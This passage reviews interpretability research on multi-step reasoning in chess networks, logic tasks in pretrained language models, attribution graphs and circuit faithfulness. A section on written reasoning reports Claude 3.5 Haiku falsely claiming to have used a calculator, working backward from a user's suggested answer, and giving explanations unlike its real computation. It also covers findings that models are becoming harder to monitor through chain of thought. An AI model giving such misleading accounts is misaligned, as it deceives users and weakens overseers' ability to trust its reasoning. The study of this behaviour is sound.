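The two interventions matter most, but their effects are averages over very different puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move landed elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in lines without checkmate. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh.

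Planning should involve more than one line of play. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network was split between two good first moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of starting the other, as expected if the two lines were competing. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a similar conclusion about BT4, a newer Leela network. They decomposed its activations into features, which each tend to mark one recognisable thing, such as a piece or a threat. The 100 features with the most influence on the best move and the 100 for the second-best overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to develop its candidate moves largely in parallel.

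Cruz concedes that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces favours a knight sacrifice and a later rook move, without deriving one from the other. The Sokoban evidence is stronger on this point because researchers can see in the weights how one step of a plan produces the next.

### Puzzles solved halfway through the network

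All of these studies examine what happens when look-ahead succeeds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for positions in which the network finds the right move internally but then plays a different one.

They adapted the logit lens to the original Leela network. To read a layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result for all 64 squares to the part of the network that scores moves. This produced move scores at every layer, so they could run a chess tournament between the layers. The ratings rose from 351 for the input to 993 at layer 5, stayed almost flat until layer 11, and then climbed through 1,356 and 1,670 to 2,268 for the complete network.

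Better layers fail on some puzzles that worse layers solve. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if an intermediate layer solves it but the complete network doesn't. They applied the filters that Jenner and colleagues had used to find hard puzzles, and also required the network to play the rest of the line confidently once the correct first moves had been played. This gave them 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones for comparison.

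In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the winning line gives up material, and in 76.9% the correct first move is a check. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

An intermediate layer could have found such moves without any look-ahead. Early layers favour captures and checks, which are often right in puzzles, and with more than a dozen layers, one will sometimes be right by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The results resembled those on solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The third move's square was again unusually important, and cutting the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

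By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. To test the harder claim that the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead, they took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after the second-last layer. Cutting the weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, and also cutting a corresponding weight in another head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting each head's largest other weight instead did so in only 7.5%. These are minimum figures, since the information may have other routes. Still, the evidence that look-ahead produced a solution the network then rejected is firm for a large minority of these puzzles and only suggestive for the rest.

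There is also a sense in which the network hasn't solved these puzzles. Besides scoring moves, it estimates the chance of winning:

| Average estimated chance of winning | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| In the puzzle position | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| After the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

After the correct move is played, the network evaluates most forgotten positions as good, and in 97.0% of cases it rates the resulting position above the one reached by the move it chose. But this evaluation requires a second forward pass, on the new position. In the first pass, an intermediate layer ranks the correct move highest although the network has not established that the position is won.

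### What overrides the solution

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network would still solve the puzzle if it stopped after its last attention layer, so the change to a wrong answer usually happens in the final feed-forward layer.

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used the evaluation formulas of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers wrote separate scores for things like king safety and threats. For each layer, they computed the average change in a score c that its move probabilities would bring about:

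Δc = sum over legal moves m of p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the king-safety score by 20 and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer assigns 80% probability to the sacrifice and 20% to the quiet move, its Δc, the probability-weighted average change in the score, is −14. Reversing the probabilities gives +4. On 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the early and middle layers tended to give more probability to attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly gave it to moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

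Sandmann and colleagues then calculated which direction in the activations after layer 13 would make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, and added a vector in that direction, half as long as a typical activation. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously missed and lost 129 it had previously solved, which raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Adding vectors in random directions had much less effect.

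The experiment shows that a bias toward safe moves helps keep the network from playing the right move. It is weaker evidence that steering only uncovers hidden solutions. On the ordinary puzzles, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles had no hidden solution to uncover. Some of the improvement probably comes from a general bias toward aggressive moves, which often solve puzzles.

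Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in BT4. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raises the queen move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but suppressing the feature that detects it raises the move to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. This is one position, and the suppressed feature is in the first layer, so the case supports the role of defence but not the late override.

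These errors do not seem to come from a training objective that favors quiet moves. Leela's network learns to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its effort went to the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have been trained to play the solution. The researchers suggest that the network learned a preference that is sensible in most games and applied it to rare positions where it is wrong. The ratings fit this explanation, since the last layer that spoils these puzzles also adds about 600 points to the network's playing strength.

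### Does the algorithm decide the move?

Sandmann and colleagues conclude from the forgotten puzzles that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to show that the algorithm decides the output. A researcher who had only a correct description of look-ahead would predict that the network plays the winning move. In these puzzles the look-ahead works, but the network plays a different move.

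A defender of the earlier work can reply that Jenner and colleagues claimed only that a network can learn to look ahead, and that one well-documented example is enough to show this. They kept only puzzles that the network solves, wrote that they were "not claiming that Leela uses look-ahead in every state", and named the interaction between look-ahead and simple heuristics as an open question. The forgotten puzzles even strengthen their claim, since they show the same mechanism in positions that nobody had selected for success.

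The reply defends the original claim, but it also shows a limit of that selection of puzzles. If the network solves every puzzle in the sample, the move that look-ahead supports is always the move the network plays. Interventions can then show that look-ahead contributes to the choice, but not what happens when another consideration opposes it. Jenner and colleagues also excluded unsolved puzzles because they saw no reason to expect the network to represent the best line when it fails to play that line, but in thousands of such puzzles it does represent it.

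Sandmann and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the network computes the solution but does not use it. In one forgotten mate in two, the correct move ends up with a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the weight in L12H12 reduces this to 1.0%, so look-ahead still affects the output. Other contributions outweigh it, and the network plays the move with the highest total.

How much this forgetting matters depends on the positions. About one hard puzzle was forgotten for every three solved. On the ordinary puzzles, the steering results imply that only about 450 of 10,000 were forgotten, well under half of the network's failures. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran their causal experiments on only one network.

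The Sokoban study comes closer to showing that a plan decides the move, because Taufeeque and colleagues traced the plan from the path channels to the channels that determine the next action. Nobody has done this for Leela. Sandmann and colleagues can say roughly where the override happens and which preferences it reflects, but not how the final layer carries it out. Without knowing that, researchers can use a description of look-ahead to predict a sacrifice only when the network's preference for safe moves is too weak to prevent it.

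## Logic and multi-step questions in pretrained language models

The Sokoban and chess networks were trained only on their games, but a language model's general training text includes few examples of any particular artificial logic problem. The mechanism the model uses on such a problem must therefore have developed mostly for other purposes. If skills are reusable parts, these models should have them without being trained specifically for them. In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues looked for such skills in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, which have roughly 7, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

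### The first word of a proof

Their problem has five variables that can be true or false, two rules and three facts:

`A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?`

Each prompt includes four or six solved examples before the problem, which lead the model to answer with a short proof, such as "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." If the facts don't settle the question, the proof should end in "undetermined". For example, if D is false, the rule "D implies E" doesn't determine whether E is true.

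The researchers analysed only the forward pass that produces the first word of the proof. In that pass, the model has to find the rule about C, look up A and B, and choose A as the fact to cite. The later words are easier because the model can build on what it has already written. On problems with "or", every incorrect proof had the wrong first word.

To find the components involved, they changed the C in the question to E, which changes the correct first word from A to D. They patched one attention head at a time from the E prompt into the C prompt and measured how far the logit difference moved from A towards D. For the two smaller models, D was always true in the problem. If D had been false, A would have been the only true variable, and a model could have named A without looking at the rules.

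On "or" problems, Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B, which also had to handle "and", was correct 86% of the time according to the main text, but nearly perfect according to an appendix. Mistral's errors came mostly from the rule with "or". When the question was about E, Mistral was right 96% of the time.

### Four families of attention heads

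In Gemma-2-9B, 13 of the 672 attention heads stood out. Feed-forward layers had little effect, apart from the first, which seems to do basic processing of the tokens. Hong and colleagues sorted the 13 heads into four families that work roughly in sequence:

| Family | Heads | Where they act | What a typical head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | The variable in the question | The conclusion of the matching rule (over 85% of its attention) |
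| Rule-moving | 3 | The colon before the answer | The variable in the question (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | 4 | The colon before the answer | The sentence with the relevant fact (about 60%) |
| Decision | 2 | The colon before the answer | The variable to name (about 80%) |

For the question about C, the locating heads attend from the C in the question to the C in the rule "A or B implies C" and collect information about the rule. The moving heads bring this information to the final position. There, the fact-processing heads look up "A is true", and the decision heads attend to A, which the model then writes.

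Attention weights alone would be weak evidence for these roles, so the researchers also patched separate parts of each head. Patching a locating head's query vector had a large effect, which means the question determines where the head attends. For a moving head, only the information it carries mattered. The head attends to the same place whatever the question is, but the information at that place changes.

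A further test swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer but changes the position a locating head must attend to. Replacing the heads' keys for the rules with those from the swapped prompt should therefore make a locating head attend to the wrong rule and hurt the model's performance. The model did worse, and the keys with the largest effect belonged to the locating heads.

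Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse some attention heads within the same proof. After writing "A is true", both models must output the rule they used, and they reuse their rule-locating and decision heads for this step. This is a small but direct example of a model reusing a skill within a longer task.

### Sufficient for what?

To test whether these 13 heads are enough, the researchers ran only those heads normally on the C prompt, from the queried variable onwards, and fixed all other heads at their activations from the E prompt. A score of 1 means the model prefers A to D as strongly as usual, and −1 means it prefers D to A just as strongly.

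| Heads running normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The circuit nearly restores the normal preference, and it needs all four families of heads to do so. Mistral's circuit has the same four families, but one of its heads belongs to two of them. That head locates the rule at the queried variable's position and processes facts at the colon's position.

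The test shows that 13 heads carry nearly all of the effect of changing the question. The 94% does not measure their share of the model's reasoning. The two prompts are identical until the queried variable, so every head that processes the rules and facts before that point has the same activations in both. Fixing those heads changes nothing, and the circuit can rely on any amount of their computation. The test also left the feed-forward layers free to change. Hong and colleagues define the circuit narrowly, as the part that responds to the question, and write that "verifying the sufficiency of a reasoning circuit is a major open problem".

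The same limit weakens one of their broader conclusions, that the models reason "lazily" and leave the rules and facts mostly unprocessed until the question arrives, because an experiment that changes only the question can't detect earlier processing. In a separate experiment on Mistral, they flipped the truth values of A and B. Patching the keys of one group of heads at the facts then moved the answer about a third of the way, so the model reads truth values directly from the facts after seeing the question. This fits lazy reasoning, but most of the effect is still unexplained.

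When the researchers flipped the truth values in Gemma-2-9B, they also found a head in layer 27, outside the circuit, that had a large effect on the answer. They suspect that it passes on information from the fact-processing heads but didn't confirm this.

The circuit also doesn't explain why Gemma-2-9B fails on about one "or" problem in six. The researchers leave error analysis to future work, and for Mistral they measured the decision heads' attention only on problems the model solved. Measuring it on the failed problems would be useful, because in the chess puzzles that Leela "forgot", a mechanism found in solved puzzles was often present in failures as well.

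### A larger model and a much smaller one

Gemma-2-27B has heads of the same four kinds, but its fact-processing heads often influence the answer directly, bypassing the decision heads. It also has "logical-operator" heads, which attend to the word "and" or "or" in the rule. When A is true and B is false, changing "or" to "and" changes the fact the model should cite from A to B, and patching these heads between the two versions has a strong effect. The analysis of this model is less complete than those of the other two and includes no sufficiency test.

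The extra heads that the researchers present as a difference between the 27B and 9B models may come from the problems tested rather than the size of the model. The researchers studied the 9B model only on problems with "or", where it never needs to tell the two operators apart.

They also trained small transformers from scratch on a longer version of the problem, with two rules in succession between a fact and a conclusion. The smallest to reach 100% accuracy had three layers of three heads each and no feed-forward layers, whereas the models with billions of parameters make mistakes.

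This network doesn't separate the steps. Its second layer writes a signal along one direction at the position of the variable in the question. The signal is positive if the question concerns the plain chain of rules and negative if it concerns the chain with "and" or "or". For the plain chain, the answer is already at that position, where a linear probe reads it with over 97% accuracy, and the third layer only copies it. For the other chain, the first two layers favour variables with a suitable truth value (true for "or", false for "and"), and the third layer picks one that belongs to the right rule.

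When the researchers subtracted the signal on 500 questions about the plain chain, the network consistently gave the correct first word for the other chain instead. Adding the signal to questions about the other chain redirected over 95% of the third layer's attention to the queried variable, but the network still failed to give the plain chain's answer in over 90% of cases. Probes suggest it failed because it doesn't compute that answer unless the question requires it.

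Hong and colleagues contrast these mixed steps with the modular circuits of the pretrained models. Depth alone explains part of the contrast, because a three-layer network cannot run four kinds of attention head in sequence, so it has to combine some steps. Training a deeper network from scratch on the same problem would make the comparison fairer.

### Tracing a single prompt through learned features

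Hong and colleagues knew in advance which steps the problem required and designed a change to the prompt to expose them. Researchers at Anthropic developed a method for cases where the steps aren't known in advance. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between a single prompt and the model's next word.

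Individual neurons make poor units for such a diagram because most respond to several unrelated things. The method therefore starts with a stand-in for the model, which the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls a "replacement model". The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some respond to Texas, for example, and others to numbers that end in 6. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
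2. Run one prompt, keeping the original model's attention patterns fixed. Wherever the features don't reproduce the original activations, add an error term to make up the difference.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word, and remove the weak connections.
4. Group features with similar meanings and roles by hand.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or activate a group, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

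The last step matters most because the graph describes the stand-in and is only a hypothesis about the model itself. But this step isn't always an independent check. When the researchers intervene, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

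The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". This is a two-hop question because it requires one fact about Dallas and another about Texas. The prompt never mentions Texas, and both facts come from the model's weights, whereas in a variable lookup the prompt supplies every link. The model might also have memorised the direct association between Dallas and Austin.

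The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, features for "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals, and the Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin".

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Lindsey and colleagues then took the California features from the same question asked about Oakland and activated them in place of the Texas features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

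The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. If it had only memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair, replacing Texas with California should not have produced Sacramento. The experiment doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes to the normal answer. Some substitutions of places other than US states, which may fit the mechanism less well, worked only when the researchers activated the new features more strongly. Counting correct answers to two-hop questions can't distinguish the intermediate step from the shortcut.

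### Addition, in and out of arithmetic

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two sets of features in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, effectively applying a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Neither set can add the numbers by itself, so studying only one would not explain how the model does addition.

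The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active outside arithmetic problems, for example in a list of references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume dates from 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helps to predict the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

This is some of the best evidence that a skill found in a simple problem also operates in tasks that nobody designed to test it. The mechanism for the last digit is the same in both. But the model must first work out that a list of references calls for addition, and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future work.

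A model that reuses addition inside a larger problem must also avoid giving the sum as its answer. For example, the model correctly completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27, but its features for 4 + 5 push it to write "9" straight away, which would be right if the sum were the whole problem. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, make the model use 9 as an intermediate value instead. Studying only sums would show where the 9 comes from but not why the model doesn't write it.

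### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs give them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They chose their published examples from that quarter, call them a biased sample, and add that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is informal, but few other studies of circuits report how often their methods fail.

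The second step of the procedure takes attention patterns as given, so the graph can show what information an attention head moves but not why the head attends to particular positions. Solving the logic problem depends mostly on attending to the right positions. The circuit in *A Implies B* consists of attention heads that find the right rule and fact, and the feed-forward layers, which attribution graphs describe best, hardly matter. A graph of the kind used for the Dallas question would therefore probably miss the most important steps. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns and include them in the graphs.

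### What the natural setting adds and costs

Circuits in pretrained models show which mechanisms form during training on ordinary text, whereas a network trained on one artificial task shows only that a mechanism can form. Mistral-7B and the smaller Gemma model, which come from different companies, developed the same four families of attention heads, although neither was specifically trained to separate rules from facts. The three-stage circuit for abstract patterns also recurs across several model families. This recurrence makes it more plausible that skills are natural units and not just convenient ways for researchers to divide a problem.

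The drawback is that the problems have to be short. The logic problem requires applying a single rule to the facts, and the Dallas question has two hops. Unmodified models can follow only about two to four lines of variable assignments without writing out the steps, so a much longer problem would leave little successful reasoning to analyse in one forward pass. Hong and colleagues list longer chains of rules as still to be tested.

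Explanations of pretrained models are also less complete than explanations of small networks can be. Brinkmann and colleagues could account for most of what a six-layer network did on short paths. In a pretrained model, researchers explain the difference between two prompts, or how one prompt leads to one word, and leave most of the network's activity unexplained.

### Does the written reasoning do the work?

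Language models usually solve longer problems by writing out the steps. These steps may be part of the computation, with each line supplying a result that the next line needs. Or the model may compute the answer internally and then write a justification for it, in which case readers would learn little from the text about how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku performs only some of the calculations it claims to. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed the model computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

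In a third case, the problem asked for five times that cosine, and the user claimed to have calculated an answer of 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its written steps to reach the new number, whereas in the square-root problem it kept to the correct result whatever the user suggested. The graph doesn't explain why the model turned to the user's number, since that depends on attention.

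A model's account of a finished calculation is no more reliable. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph for its answer shows the two parallel routes and no carrying. The model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, separately from how it learned to add.

A model can also combine results by writing them out when it has not combined them internally. In one prompt, the model had to join the first letters of four words to spell "bomb". A separate group of features promoted each letter, but no feature represented the whole word until the model had written it. The model began to answer a request that it normally refuses.

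These are single prompts, and the model couldn't solve two of the arithmetic ones. Kudo and colleagues tested nine models more systematically using their arithmetic programs, such as `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, A = ?`.

An earlier title of their study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), names the two possibilities. If a model computes the answer before writing the steps, a probe should be able to read A's value, 6, before the first step. If it computes the answer while writing the steps, the intermediate values and the answer should become readable only as it writes. Their probes and patching experiments support the second possibility.

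A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence by itself, but this result is consistent with the patching experiments and with how few linked lookups models can do without writing out the steps. It also doesn't contradict the cosine example, because the programs contain no suggested answer to work back from and the models could do every step.

### Hidden states from failed reasoning

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, April 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with 1,319 test questions. Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 8.7% to 84.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 19.8% to 89.2% in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong evidence that these models need the written steps.

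The researchers took the residual stream at one token of the written reasoning, pasted it into the last position of a prompt for the answer alone, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token and about half the layers. At least one such patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, including nearly all the problems where the written reasoning had led to a wrong answer.

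Those percentages need careful interpretation because "at least one" success is counted across many attempts. A text of 150 tokens gives 2,400 patches in a model with 32 layers. The average success rate in Llama's middle layers was about 31%, so at least one success is not surprising. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7% still worked. Most of the successes therefore depend on what the patch contains, not merely on disturbing the model.

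But a patch can contain two different things: the solution, or an instruction to start reasoning step by step. What Llama wrote after a patch suggests that the instruction explains many of the successes:

| Output after the patch | Share with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| A full written solution | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

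The patches probably don't deliver the solution in most cases, because that would let the model state it at once. When the patched model answered without any steps, it was right only 10.8% of the time, barely above the 8.7% without a patch. The source of the most effective patches also suggests this. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than those from the last, and patches from verbs worked about three times as often as patches from the numbers in a calculation.

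The clearest sign is that patching a single location in that first quarter was enough for 80% of the problems, provided the model had room to write. That is close to its accuracy with ordinary written reasoning, even though the model has calculated little or nothing by that point. In failed cases, the patch may only give the model a second attempt. Patching in states from the reasoning on a different problem would help separate the two explanations, since those states could carry the instruction but not the solution.

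The study does show that some late states hold the answer. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter did best. The useful position varied from problem to problem, however, and Mehrafarin and colleagues had to search 50 or more positions. We would expect late patches to do best given Kudo and colleagues' result, because by then the model has written most of the steps.

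All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra managed maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in pretraining. The finding that models do the computation in their written reasoning would need a new test for such models, on problems too hard for them to solve without writing.

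## Whether explanations of the parts explain the whole

Suppose researchers know how a network looks up a variable, how it copies an earlier answer and how it rules out wrong ones. They might hope to explain a task that needs all three skills by putting the three explanations together. That hope rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Each skill has one mechanism, and experiments can identify it.
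2. The model uses that mechanism when a larger task requires the skill.
3. The mechanism keeps its function when it operates together with others.
4. Researchers can also explain what selects among the available mechanisms.

If any of these is false, researchers could explain every part correctly and still fail to predict what the model does.

### One skill, many circuits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a skill has a single identifiable mechanism, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The skill was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The two algorithms have different intermediate results, so an experiment should be able to distinguish them.

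In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, the researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that held the intermediate results. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 different arrangements.

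XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so many explanations can easily fit. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations that fit the same behaviour may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control that behaviour. But it matters when explanations of the parts are used to explain the whole, because two explanations that make the same predictions on every test of an isolated skill can make different ones once other components supply the inputs.

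One of their results even supports starting with larger tasks. When a single network learned several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations per gate fell as gates were added, up to about four. The network presumably had less spare capacity for alternatives. If so, the mechanism of a skill may be easier to identify in a network that also learns other skills.

Researchers can't try every circuit in a language model, but they can look for counterexamples. The standard test case is indirect object identification, in which the model must choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks that both do this perfectly but share only 4.1% of their combined parts.

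However, circuits with different parts can still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic circuit search on a copying task, in which the model reads A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varied how common the tokens in the sequences were. The search returned 75 circuits, which looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger.

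The circuits only appeared specialised. Connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency ranges were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of tokens gave different circuits. The search removes connections one by one, and if several can do the same job, small chance differences determine which one remains.

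Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The same tests detected the difference between these two circuits. So, at least for copying, it is reasonable to speak of one mechanism at the level of the computation, but not at the level of the components.

A network can contain the textbook mechanism and still depend on something else. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained five-layer attention-only transformers to make two linked lookups. They broke the weights down into simple actions, such as "attend to the previous position", and removed as many as they could. Four of the remaining actions form the textbook circuit: one attends to the previous token, two match tokens in a chain, and one reads out the result. The others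 are "aiding" actions, which reduce attention to irrelevant tokens.

| Accuracy | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Textbook and aiding actions | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| Textbook actions only | 59.4% | 71.9% |

The paper's main text calls the benefit of the aiding actions marginal, but in the first network it is 33 percentage points. A search over whole attention heads would miss some of these actions, because the same head can perform both a textbook action and an aiding one. The two networks also made their lookups in different layers.

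### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score depends heavily on details of the method. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same procedure.

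The original study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small reported a score of 87% for its circuit. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They ablated single connections instead of whole components, used activations from another prompt instead of averages, or ablated at every token position instead of selected ones. Depending on the combination, the score could be above 100% or below zero.

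The score even depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. If the researcher calculates a percentage for each prompt first, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit too.

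Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but fail to match it on many individual prompts. The average is the wrong measure for arguing from parts to whole, because solving a multi-step problem depends on each skill working on the particular input it receives.

Bayat Makou and colleagues identified another practice that inflates scores. In many studies, researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the group's own experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

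### Does the model use the mechanism in a larger task?

Explanations of the parts sometimes explain the whole. For instance, the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for the last digit of a sum also help it predict a year in a list of references. But explanations of the parts can also fail to explain the whole, as in multi-step arithmetic.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* studies a 12-layer GPT-2 trained from scratch on problems such as `a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b`. The problems had up to five steps and used arithmetic modulo 23. The network had to give the value of the last variable without writing out intermediate steps.

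When every training problem listed its equations in the order of calculation, the network scored 100% on problems of up to five steps, 99% on six and nearly 90% on seven. Patching showed that the network calculated each result at the end of its equation, then used it in later layers to calculate the next one. When the researchers restricted each token's attention to the length of a single equation, the network lost the ability completely.

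When the order of the equations varied during training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. On five-step problems with the equations in order, the network scored 92% if no equation subtracted a variable, 20% if one did and 4% if two did.

The likely reason is that the network takes a shortcut. In the example, it can ignore the variables and compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which gives the right answer, 9. This fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the network must then subtract the whole value of a. Subtracting a variable isn't simply harder, because the network trained on ordered equations did almost as well on problems with many of these subtractions as on problems with none.

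GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as more equations subtracted a variable, and three other large models from 2024 also did badly. These results fit the shortcut, but they come only from the models' answers and don't show how the models computed them. Newer models can do much more without writing out their steps.

The network trained on ordered equations also never had to find a variable by name, because each equation used the result of the one just before it. Someone with a complete account of variable lookup would expect to see that mechanism in both networks, but this one doesn't need it and the other apparently works without it.

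In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) studied whether a skill carries over from one training phase to the next. Their problems are shuffled chains of assignments in which each variable equals the previous one combined with a symmetry of a triangle. In each phase, the models saw only one kind of flip, plus the option of leaving the triangle unchanged. The models trained on chains of four variables and had to continue to six.

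Redman and colleagues compared BERT, whose layers each have their own weights, with ALBERT, which applies the same weights in every layer. Both learned the four-variable chains, but BERT was at chance on the fifth and sixth variables, while ALBERT could extend the chain. ALBERT also learned later flips faster. Its attention usually went from each assignment to the preceding one, as it would in a loop. BERT's later layers concentrated on a single token in the first assignment. The researchers call BERT's solution a shortcut, but they observed these attention patterns without intervening on them.

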